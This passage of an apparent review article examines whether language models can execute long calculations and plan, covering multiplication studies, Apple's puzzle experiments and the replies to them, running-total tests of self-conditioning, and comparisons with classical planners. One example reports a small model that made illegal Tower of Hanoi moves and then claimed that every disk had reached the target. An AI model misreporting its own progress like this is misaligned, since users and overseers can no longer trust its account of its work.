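| DeepSeek V3.1 | 74.6 | 92.4 | 20.2 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.4 | 92.0 | 18.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 91.0 | 20.6 | 42.2 |

Writing out the steps helps a model only if it carries them out correctly. Reasoning made GPT-5 nearly perfect at multiplication, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still got more than half of the products wrong.

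#### Why ordinary training fails

Multiplication is harder than addition to do in one pass because each digit of the answer depends on many pairs of digits. Number the digits of $a$ and $b$ from the right, starting at 0. Digit $k$ of the product, $c_k$, then comes from an intermediate sum $\hat c_k$, which includes the carry $r_{k-1}$ from the previous column:

$$\hat c_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_ib_j+r_{k-1},\qquad c_k=\hat c_k \bmod 10,\qquad r_k=\left\lfloor \hat c_k/10\right\rfloor.$$

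For 12 × 34, the units column gives 8, the tens column gives 4 + 6 = 10, and the hundreds column gives 3 plus the carried 1, so the answer is 408. When both numbers have four digits, the units digit of the answer depends on one product of digits, and the thousands digit depends on ten.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained two small transformers, each with two layers, to multiply four-digit numbers. The first was trained only on questions and answers, and it got less than 1% of the products right. The second was also given the written working at first, but the researchers removed a little more of it in each round of training until only the question and answer remained. This model got every product right without writing any steps.

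Two layers are therefore enough for numbers of this length, and the first model failed because of how it was trained. With ordinary training, it learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, then the third from the right, but never the four in between. These middle digits depend on pairs of digits scattered across both numbers, a pattern Bai and colleagues call long-range dependencies. The successful model learned to handle them by combining pairs of digits in its first layer, storing the results at earlier positions in the text, and using its second layer to collect those needed for each digit.

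To test this explanation, Bai and colleagues trained another model without written intermediate steps but made it predict each $\hat c_k$ as well as the answer. It learned the middle digits too. This is strong evidence that the right training signal can overcome the problem. The evidence for the paper's claim that larger models don't help is weaker. A 12-layer model failed just as badly, but the paper also cites a model with two billion parameters that reached 95% after ordinary training.

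*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the long-range dependencies in multiplication to writing each number in a single line. If the digits are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, every step involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can multiply. But the grid completes part of the task by bringing the right digits together. A language model reads text in a line, so it has to find the pairs itself.

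Small models still make many mistakes when they must answer immediately. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five open models 16,991 problems, the hardest of which required multiplying a three-digit number by a four-digit one. Accuracy ranged from 25.0% for Llama 3.2 3B to 60.8% for Qwen3.5-0.8B.

Another model, Qwen3.5-2B, gave wrong answers that differed from the true product by an average of only 1.1%. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. This pattern was weaker in the other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma. Qwen3.5-2B therefore seems to have had partial information about many of the products it got wrong, which is useful for an estimate but earns no credit under exact scoring.

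### Apple's four puzzles

Reasoning models can write down intermediate results, unlike a model that multiplies in one pass. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested how much this helps, using four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Where reasoning models collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $N$ disks to another peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^N-1$ | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
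| Checker Jumping | Swap $N$ red and $N$ blue checkers on a line with one empty space | $(N+1)^2-1$ | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry $N$ actors and their agents across a river without leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for $N=3$ | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of $N$ blocks | Roughly proportional to $N$ | By 30 blocks |

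Most of the experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without long reasoning, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Some also included o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator rejected any solution with an illegal move.

On the smallest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better at medium sizes, and all the models fell to nearly zero on the largest. As they approached that point, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although most were well below the 64,000-token limit. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

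The collapse on the Tower of Hanoi is less surprising when measured in moves. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution, so by the compounding formula it roughly squares the success rate. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight disks, which corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move. At the same accuracy, it would solve 81% of puzzles with five disks, 43% with seven, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten. A small, constant error rate per move would therefore look like a sudden collapse when success is plotted against the number of disks.

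A constant chance of error at each step doesn't explain all the failures. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves on some ten-disk puzzles but failed before move 50 on some with twelve. It was nearly perfect on the 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle, yet in River Crossing it typically went wrong by about the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare online, which would fit the cipher experiments, where models did worse on rare tasks. River Crossing also requires a search for moves that keep everyone safe, whereas the Tower of Hanoi has a known method that gives each move directly. Models may therefore fail at River Crossing because they plan badly, and at the Tower of Hanoi because they make mistakes in carrying out the method.

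#### Supplying the algorithm

Shojaee and colleagues then added a solution algorithm to the prompts for two of the puzzles, but the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. They found this surprising because following a solution should take much less work than finding one.

For the Tower of Hanoi, the prompt contained the standard recursive method: move all but the largest disk out of the way, move the largest, then move the others on top of it. Many programming lessons include this method, so the models had probably already learned it in training. If they were failing to carry out the steps, repeating the method would not help. The result therefore supports the paper's claim that models have trouble carrying out exact steps, but not its broader conclusions about reasoning.

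Shojaee and colleagues reply to this objection by pointing to Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle that gave the same result. They say that here, too, the model only had to carry out the steps. But the algorithm in the prompt is a backtracking search, which tries possible moves and returns to an earlier position after a dead end. It doesn't specify the next move. Following it by hand could take far more steps than the 24 moves in the solution, so the Checker Jumping result is weak evidence that models can't follow a known plan.

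*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of an execution failure. Qwen3-4B, a small model answering without long reasoning, made 22 correct moves on a puzzle with seven disks, then lost track of the disks and illegally put disk 5 on a peg that held the smaller disk 3. It made more invalid moves without identifying the error, and at move 63 its output stated that every disk had reached the target, although the puzzle takes at least 127 moves.

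#### A reply that began as a joke

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written mostly by Claude Opus, is the best-known reply to Apple's paper. It argues that the collapse came from the design of the tests, and its points vary in strength.

One explanation is that the models ran out of room for their answers. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens can hold the moves for a 12-disk puzzle but not a 13-disk one. An eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain a collapse at that size. The comment's first version gave a much lower limit because it assumed that models repeat the whole list of moves at every step. The corrected version corrects this assumption and places the collapse well below the limit.

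Lawsen then suggests that models choose to stop early, citing one that wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some failures on the largest puzzles, and perhaps some of the shorter chains of thought, but not wrong moves near the start. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first error with eight disks typically came at about move 40, and that a model that only cut its answer short would have made no wrong move before stopping. They also dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised paper.

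Lawsen is right that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, and that the original paper still counted every answer to those cases as a failure. The revised version leaves them out. This makes the test more credible but changes the result little, because most models were already failing with three pairs, which is solvable.

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. The models wrote one with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics. This is good evidence that the models knew the method, but a computer running the program would carry out the 32,767 moves. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data and that they wanted to test what models can do without tools. The two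 results are compatible because a model can write a correct procedure and still be unable to follow it for hundreds of steps itself.

Lawsen later disowned the comment, saying in a post quoted by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread* that it was meant as "obvious satire" and admitting to having "messed up". The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Lawsen called it a joke filled with errors. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, also cites its mathematical errors as a reason to dismiss it. The token calculation does contain errors, but the River Crossing puzzles are unsolvable regardless of Lawsen's intent.

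A separate objection was that the failures came from sampling. A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so a long answer gives it many chances to pick a bad one. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, a setting at which it always picks the most probable token. It still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine, so random choices were not the main cause. But the test doesn't rule out compounding errors, because the most probable token can also be wrong. If a model's most probable move is wrong once in every 150 moves, it will fail on long puzzles at any temperature.

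### A running total with the plan supplied

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tried to measure execution alone in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Their prompt contains a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "bread" is 14 and "chair" is −9, the totals after "bread, chair, bread" are 14, 5 and 19. The dictionary supplies all the knowledge the model needs, and the words it receives determine each step and its order.

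Sinha and colleagues first tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, which had to give each total immediately. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs, which implies an average accuracy of at most about 95.5% per turn. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge and most of the models began with almost the same accuracy.

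The compounding formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout a task, but here it fell as the turns went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the fall was not simply due to early mistakes carrying over into later totals.

#### Separating length from past mistakes

The decline had two likely causes. The growing conversation might make the task harder, or the model's own mistakes might make further mistakes more likely, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. The two effects are hard to separate in a normal run because a longer conversation usually contains more mistakes.

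Researchers separated the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of the model's earlier errors by rewriting the conversation. Before testing a model on turn 100, they replaced its earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. They measured the effect of length by how much accuracy fell between turn 1 and turn 100 when every earlier answer was correct, and the effect of errors by how much further it fell when they added errors to a conversation of the same length.

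With a correct history, the smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1, while very large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still nearly perfect. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy in the large models too. Greater size therefore largely solved the problem of length, at least for 100 turns, but did not solve self-conditioning.

This is strong evidence that earlier errors cause later ones, because Sinha and colleagues changed the earlier errors directly. They suggest that the cause is training to predict the next token. A page of sums with many mistakes is likely to contain another, so a model that continues the page in the most probable way will make one. McCoy and colleagues explained cipher errors in a similar way, though they attributed those errors to the model's tendency to produce familiar phrases.

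Qwen3 models with thinking switched on showed no self-conditioning. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct answers instead of probable continuations. The software also removes their reasoning from earlier turns, and their reasoning on the current turn did not refer to their previous answers. They may therefore have added up the words again from the beginning, which would protect them from old mistakes but take more work on every turn.

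Other remedies worked less well. Asking a model without reasoning training to write out its steps did not remove the effect. Telling models to check their earlier totals did not remove it either, and it used up the available context and sometimes introduced new arithmetic errors. Showing the model only the most recent turns did help, because the latest running total contains everything the model needs, but on many other tasks this would remove important information. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly, although voting on individual moves has since let models complete a million-step Tower of Hanoi.

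#### How many steps in one answer?

Sinha and colleagues also gave models a whole list of words at once and measured the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. No model that had to answer immediately managed more than six words. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four words, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed more than 100. The table shows the results for four other reasoning models, with the step accuracy that the compounding formula implies.

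| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5 could handle a list five times as long as Claude 4 Sonnet could, but this implies a difference of only about 0.04 percentage points in accuracy per step, which a test of single steps would hardly have detected.

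### What a running total leaves out

Addition gives the same result in any order, so a transformer could in principle compute a running total by looking up all the numbers in parallel and adding them in one pass. GPT-5's 2,176 steps may therefore not be 2,176 operations that depend on each other. A future model could do much better on this test by learning to add in parallel, without improving at tasks whose steps must be done in order.

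Sinha and colleagues say that the turn-by-turn version avoids this problem because the words arrive one at a time. But the earlier words remain in the conversation, so a model can add them up again. To test a more sequential task, they replaced the numbers with two-by-two matrices, whose product depends on their order. Theorists generally believe that no circuit of fixed depth can multiply arbitrarily long lists of such matrices.

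The models failed to multiply even two matrices without reasoning, but could multiply many more with it. The failure is weak evidence about long sequences, since multiplying two matrices takes only eight multiplications and four additions, most of which can be done in parallel. The improvement does suggest that reasoning helps with more than addition.

A running total also involves no decisions. Agents doing real work choose among many actions, can often reach a goal in several ways, and may be able to undo a mistake. Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from three agent tests and found something similar in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. In one shopping task, an agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These figures depend on the researchers' own judgment of written descriptions of the failures.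 An agent may also repeat a bad search because it cannot come up with a better one, so this evidence is much weaker than the evidence from the altered histories.

The average step accuracy can also mislead. *LEAD* (2026) found that errors in long tasks cluster on a few hard steps. Suppose 999 steps always succeed and one succeeds 20% of the time. The average step accuracy is 99.92%, so the formula predicts a 45% chance of finishing, but the true chance is 20%. *LEAD* also found that splitting a task into isolated steps made execution more reliable than just shortening the text the model could see. So clearing away old mistakes may not be enough when a particular step is hard.

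### Newer models on a harder calculation

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on a different kind of long calculation. The model has to reconstruct a hidden logical formula one term at a time. It receives the terms found so far and 32 examples, each a row of zeros and ones with the formula's output. For every example, it must work out what the known terms contribute and remove that from the output. It then uses the results to identify the next term from 220 possibilities.

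The more known terms there are, the more work the model has to do. With 127 known terms, about half are switched on in a typical example, so removing their effects from all 32 examples takes roughly 2,000 small calculations. The model always receives the correct earlier terms, so any failure must come from its work on the current term rather than from mistakes carried over from earlier ones.

| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Claude Opus 4.8, with code |
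|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

Server errors caused four of GPT-5.6 Sol's six failures with code at 255 terms. Both models could therefore write a program that solved the problem, but they almost always failed when they had to do the calculation without code. The task is too different from a running total to show whether these models would beat GPT-5's 2,176 steps, but it shows that some strong models still failed at long exact calculations without tools in 2026.

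Koplow and colleagues also ran a version of Apple's test with a supplied algorithm, using two small Qwen3 reasoning models. After a model had solved one step by running code, they left its working program in the conversation, gave it examples for the next step and no longer let it run code. The model could revise its answer up to three times. Neither model could carry out its own correct program by hand, and neither got more than 0.4% of the answers right, which is no better than guessing.

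## Planning tests with machine-checked plans

The running-total experiments tested execution alone. In a planning test, the model must also work out which steps to take. Since 2022, researchers have used such tests to argue about whether language models can plan at all. GPT-4 solved about a third of a set of small block-stacking puzzles in 2023, but by 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro was solving more tasks than the best specialised planning programs. However, these tests give the model complete rules and let it finish the plan before any step is carried out, and older models did much worse when they had to act one step at a time.

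### A three-block example

A formal planning task consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. The state is a list of facts, such as "B is on the table". Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold beforehand, and effects, which are the facts it adds and deletes. In Blocksworld, a well-known planning puzzle, an arm can pick up a block from the table, put it back down, stack it on another block or unstack it. The arm holds one block at a time and can lift only a clear block, meaning one with nothing on top.

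Suppose C sits on A, B stands alone, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions:

| Action | Must be true before | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | C is on A, C is clear, the arm is empty | The arm holds C, A is clear |
| Put down C | The arm holds C | C is on the table and clear |
| Pick up B | B is on the table and clear, the arm is empty | The arm holds B |
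| Stack B on C | The arm holds B, C is clear | B is on C |
| Pick up A | A is on the table and clear, the arm is empty | The arm holds A |
| Stack A on B | The arm holds A, B is clear | A is on B |

A program called a validator checks a plan by updating the list of facts after each action. An action $a$ is possible in state $s$ only if $\text{pre}(a)\subseteq s$, and it produces the new state

$$s'=(s\setminus \text{del}(a))\cup \text{add}(a).$$

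The plan is valid if every action is possible when its turn comes and the final state contains every fact in the goal. VAL, the standard validator, reads tasks and plans written in PDDL, a formal language for planning. If the plan above began by picking up A, VAL would reject it at the first step and report that A was not clear.

Planning researchers call this puzzle the Sussman anomaly because working on either half of the goal first makes the other half harder. Putting A on B as soon as A is clear achieves half the goal but covers B, which still has to go on C. Undoing that mistake raises the total from six actions to ten. Putting B on C at the very start leaves A underneath both blocks.

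### PlanBench and Mystery Blocksworld

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turned puzzles like this into a standard test for language models. The prompt describes the rules in English and gives one solved example, and VAL checks the model's plan for a new puzzle. GPT-4 solved 34.3% of 600 Blocksworld puzzles, and an instruction-trained version of GPT-3 solved 6.8%. Any valid plan counted, so GPT-4 got credit for one puzzle in which it moved a block that was already in a suitable place and used six actions where four would do.

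The test also has a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which changes only the names. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and a block that sits on another "craves" it. The prompt states every rule in the new vocabulary, so the puzzle is unchanged for a planning program. GPT-4's score fell to 4.3% with these misleading names and to 2% when random strings replaced them.

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) took such results as evidence that models retrieve approximate plans from memory rather than construct them. Claude 3 Opus solved 59.3% of the ordinary puzzles without an example and none of the disguised ones. They also argued that a system that takes constant time to produce each token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. They thought others had mistaken knowledge about planning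 for planning. For example, a model can produce a sensible outline for a wedding, but nobody checks whether each step is possible at that point in the plan.

Kambhampati and colleagues also did not expect models to fix their own plans. When GPT-4 criticised its own answers to graph-colouring problems, its results got worse because it failed to recognise correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones. The researchers therefore proposed LLM-Modulo, in which the model suggests plans and outside programs check them and return feedback until one passes.

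The renaming result is good evidence that GPT-4 was not simply applying the rules in its prompt. It doesn't show that GPT-4 was only retrieving plans, since unfamiliar words could also make the rules harder to follow. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed the terms of Blocksworld a few at a time, and their model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model never refused, but it wrote more malformed and impossible actions. In that case, familiar names helped but weren't essential. The constant-time argument applies only to a single pass, not to a chain of thought.

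The first reasoning models weakened the case further. In September 2024, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) called o1's performance on PlanBench a "quantum improvement", though still far from a perfect score. A month later, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) added that the gains took a great deal of computation and that there was no guarantee a plan was correct.

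### Language models against classical planners

PlanBench's Blocksworld puzzles have at most five blocks and need at most 16 actions. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp set much harder tasks in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), which they updated in 2026 with newer models. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. Each model received the PDDL files and had one attempt at each task, without tools. VAL checked the plans.

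The strongest classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, which had won one of the competition's tracks, solved 234 tasks with a limit of 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. GPT-5 solved 205, about the same as LAMA, an older planner that researchers often use for comparison. Earlier GPT models solved far fewer tasks. GPT-3.5 solved none, and GPT-4.1 solved 20.

Corrêa and colleagues then replaced all the names with random strings. In the table, "scrambled" refers to this version, and each domain has 45 tasks.

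| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled | GPT-5 | GPT-5, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (painting a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
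| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead comes from Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions. On the other six domains combined, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini 156. The overall result supports the claim that the best models now compete with planners, but a different choice of domains could easily put Scorpion Maidu ahead.

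Gemini's weak results probably have different causes in different domains. Miconic needs almost no search, because a lift can always carry its passengers one at a time. But its tasks have up to 470 passengers, and LAMA's longest Miconic plan has 1,438 steps, so Gemini's failures there may well be errors in execution. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Rovers requires the model to coordinate up to 29 vehicles, and Gemini solved about half as many of its tasks as Scorpion Maidu.

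Models can sometimes write very long plans correctly. GPT-5 found a valid Miconic plan with 1,729 steps. By the compounding formula, a model must get each step right about 99.96% of the time to have a 50% chance of writing a plan that long without an error.

#### Names and familiar puzzles

With random names, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro only about 6% fewer. Some of Gemini's small drop could be chance, since it had one attempt per task and solved four more Transport tasks in the scrambled version. It also wrote much longer chains of thought for the scrambled tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. GPT-4 had solved almost no five-block puzzles with scrambled names, so the newer models' smaller drops are a large change.

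Recognising the original puzzles doesn't seem to explain Gemini's success on the scrambled tasks. In its written reasoning, Gemini often identified the original puzzle from the structure of the rules, for example recognising Sokoban from a grid and objects that the player pushes. Corrêa and colleagues found that it did this consistently for Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and never for the other four domains. If its success depended on recognition, scrambling should have hurt it more in those other four, but its total fell by seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others.

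A model can also solve new tasks with a familiar method. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch, a well-known strategy that always works. The classical planners in this comparison have no such built-in strategies and must start a new search for each puzzle. The models' scores therefore reflect their knowledge of planning problems as well as their search ability.

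The planners run on a single processor core and often finish within seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run and solved only 157 tasks. According to Corrêa and colleagues, classical planners also keep a decisive advantage when a task requires the shortest possible plan.

### Shortest plans for very tall towers

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, examined how efficient a model's plans are. Their puzzles use towers of blocks, some of which are targets that the model must dig out and assemble into a new tower. In the basic version, no tower contains more than one target, and the bottom block of the new tower is already on the table. The length of the shortest plan is then

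$$C_{\text{opt}}=\sum_{b}2\,\text{depth}(b)+2(n-1),$$

where $\text{depth}(b)$ is the number of blocks above target $b$ and $n$ is the number of targets. Each covering block takes two actions to move to the table, and each target after the first takes two actions to stack. With seven blocks above one target and three above another, the shortest plan has $2\times(7+3)+2=22$ actions.

Bohnet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on four series of increasingly large puzzles. The paper's main text gives a success rate of about 58% for both Harvest series, but its detailed results list far fewer valid plans. The table uses the detailed results, which match the paper's percentages for optimal plans.

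| Series | What increases | Valid plans | Valid plans of the shortest length |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers | Height of the towers, with one target in all | 13 of 48 | 13 |
| Grand Challenge | Height, number of towers and number of targets | 16 of 33 | 16 |
| Harvest | Number of towers, with one target in each | 14 of 43 | 9 |
| Interleaved Harvest | Number of towers, with two targets in each | 18 of 50 | 5 |

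When Gemini succeeded in the first two series, its plan was always as short as possible, even at 619 steps. The plans are impressive, but the puzzles are easier than their size suggests. Finding a shortest Blocksworld plan is hard in general because goals can interfere, as in the three-block example. With only one target in each tower, a planner can solve each tower separately and add up the results, so a simple formula gives the answer.

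Putting two targets in each tower removes that shortcut. Gemini found valid plans about as often as in the ordinary Harvest series (36% compared with 33%), but only 10% of its attempts were optimal, down from 21%. The longer plans typically used 25–35% more actions than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that the model used a less efficient way of clearing towers when it could no longer treat them independently.

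There was also no clear puzzle size below which Gemini was reliable. In High Towers, it solved a puzzle that needed 275 steps, failed at 301, succeeded at 373 and 405, failed at 455 and succeeded again at 479. Many of the invalid plans had the right number of steps, so the model may have chosen the right strategy and then named the wrong block in some step. On the largest puzzles it failed completely, in one case writing 16 steps for a task that needed 1,614.

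Bohnet and colleagues also rewrote the puzzles as changes to an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks or towers. Gemini solved 14 of the High Towers puzzles in this form and 14 in the Grand Challenge, close to its results with blocks. Its chains of thought averaged about 47 tokens per step of the shortest plan, which supports the idea that it worked through the puzzles step by step rather than recalling finished answers.

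The comparison with classical planners is less informative. LAMA solved 24 of the 174 puzzles and Gemini solved 61, but LAMA had only 60 seconds per puzzle, compared with the 30 minutes that Corrêa and colleagues allowed. In 2025, Apple's researchers saw reasoning models collapse on Blocksworld by 30 blocks, so Gemini 3 Pro's progress is clear without comparing it with planners.

### The short-sighted first step

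Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion at about the same time. They argue that step-by-step reasoning amounts to a greedy policy, which always takes the action that looks best now:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a}\hat r(s,a),$$

where $\hat r(s,a)$ scores action $a$ in state $s$ by its immediate appeal. A greedy policy can fail badly. Suppose one of two actions looks better but leads nowhere, while the other leads to a large reward one step later. The greedy policy gets nothing, however large the missed reward. Putting A on B too early in the three-block puzzle is the same kind of mistake, except that there the arm can undo it.

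In the main experiments, the model answered questions by following links between entities in a database, usually over one to four steps. Every database contained a path to the answer. Wang and colleagues called a first move a trap if it scored well immediately but made the answer unreachable or much further away. They compared four ways of choosing a move. The table gives averages over three sets of questions.

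| Method | Chose a trap first | Average step of first error | Recovered after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-looking next step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search, keeping eight partial paths | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Looking two steps ahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

The paper's own method, FLARE, simulates possible futures several steps ahead, has a language model score each whole path, and uses those scores to revise its estimate of how good the first move is. It then takes one action and plans again. On the hardest questions, FLARE raised average accuracy from 59.8% to 71.8% across several models, including Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o.

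The first move caused many of the failures. The methods performed about equally well when Wang and colleagues forced them all to start with a correct move, and they all failed when forced to start with a trap. Beam search kept more options but ranked them by the same short-sighted scores, so it chose traps even more often than the greedy method. Looking ahead also has limits, because a reward can always lie just beyond the last simulated step.

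The argument's weak point is its claim that reasoning is greedy. A model can consider a move's consequences in its chain of thought before committing to it. In one of Bohnet and colleagues' examples, Gemini listed the blocks above each target, ordered the moves and checked them before its first action, according to a summary of its reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested older models without reasoning training and prescribed how they chose each move. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, a model trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time and FLARE 77.8%, a difference of less than one task in 200. The evidence for looking ahead is strong, but a model may be able to learn to do it without a separate search program.

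### Planning first or acting step by step

These papers used different models and tasks, so comparing them can't show how much harder it is to act one step at a time than to write a complete plan. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gave the same four models the same tasks in both forms. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were older and had no reasoning training. In one form, the model read a description and wrote a complete plan. In the other, it acted through tools, could check the current state at any time, and failed if it attempted an impossible action.

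GPT-4o did best in both settings, solving 77.5% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan and 40% when it acted step by step. All four models did worse when acting step by step. This was in principle no harder, because an agent could read the description, write the whole plan privately and then carry it out, and the limit on tool calls was high enough for every successful plan in the study.

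The agents rarely did this. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan, relying on beliefs about the state that they seldom checked. Only 7.3% of actions followed a fresh look at the state, even though the instructions advised looking when unsure. About two-thirds of attempts at solvable tasks ended with an impossible action. Adding a second copy of the model to criticise each action didn't help, since the critic had only the same history and couldn't inspect the state.

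A model that writes a complete plan before acting can notice that block A must not go on block B yet and remove that move, whereas an agent that has already made the move must repair the damage, if the task allows it. A formal puzzle also lists every action and its consequences. An agent that runs a simulated business has to discover many of these as it goes, and may learn only weeks later that an early decision was bad.

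The same study included ten tasks with no solution, such as deliveries to a city whose only truck had been removed. The models recognised that these tasks were unsolvable in 8.9% of attempts, and otherwise usually produced a plan that couldn't work. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite a similar weakness in o1-preview, which recognised 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld puzzles in 2024. Both Corrêa and colleagues and Bohnet and colleagues used only solvable tasks, so the high scores they report don't show whether newer models can recognise unsolvable ones.

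### What remains of the claim that models cannot plan

The claim is now false as a general statement. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes valid plans for new tasks with random names, and some models' plans run to hundreds of steps. No model could have memorised those plans whole. A weaker claim, that models often retrieve a general method and adapt it to the puzzle, fits Gemini's behaviour in Blocksworld well. But adapting a known method to a new state while satisfying every precondition is a large part of planning.

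Kambhampati and colleagues' practical advice to check a language model's plans with an external validator has held up better than their theory. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 tasks, and an invalid plan can look just like a valid one. A classical planner that runs out of time returns no plan, which is much safer. A validator gives a language model the same protection by rejecting invalid plans, and it needs little computation. Valmeekam and colleagues found in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* that o1 also solved more problems when combined with a validator.

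That protection requires a formal description of the task, which most real work lacks. The evidence that models can plan is also strongest where such a description exists. None of these studies tested a frontier reasoning model on the same tasks both with a complete plan and one action at a time, so they can't show whether the gap that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found in older models has closed.

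## Agents running businesses, playing games and doing professional work

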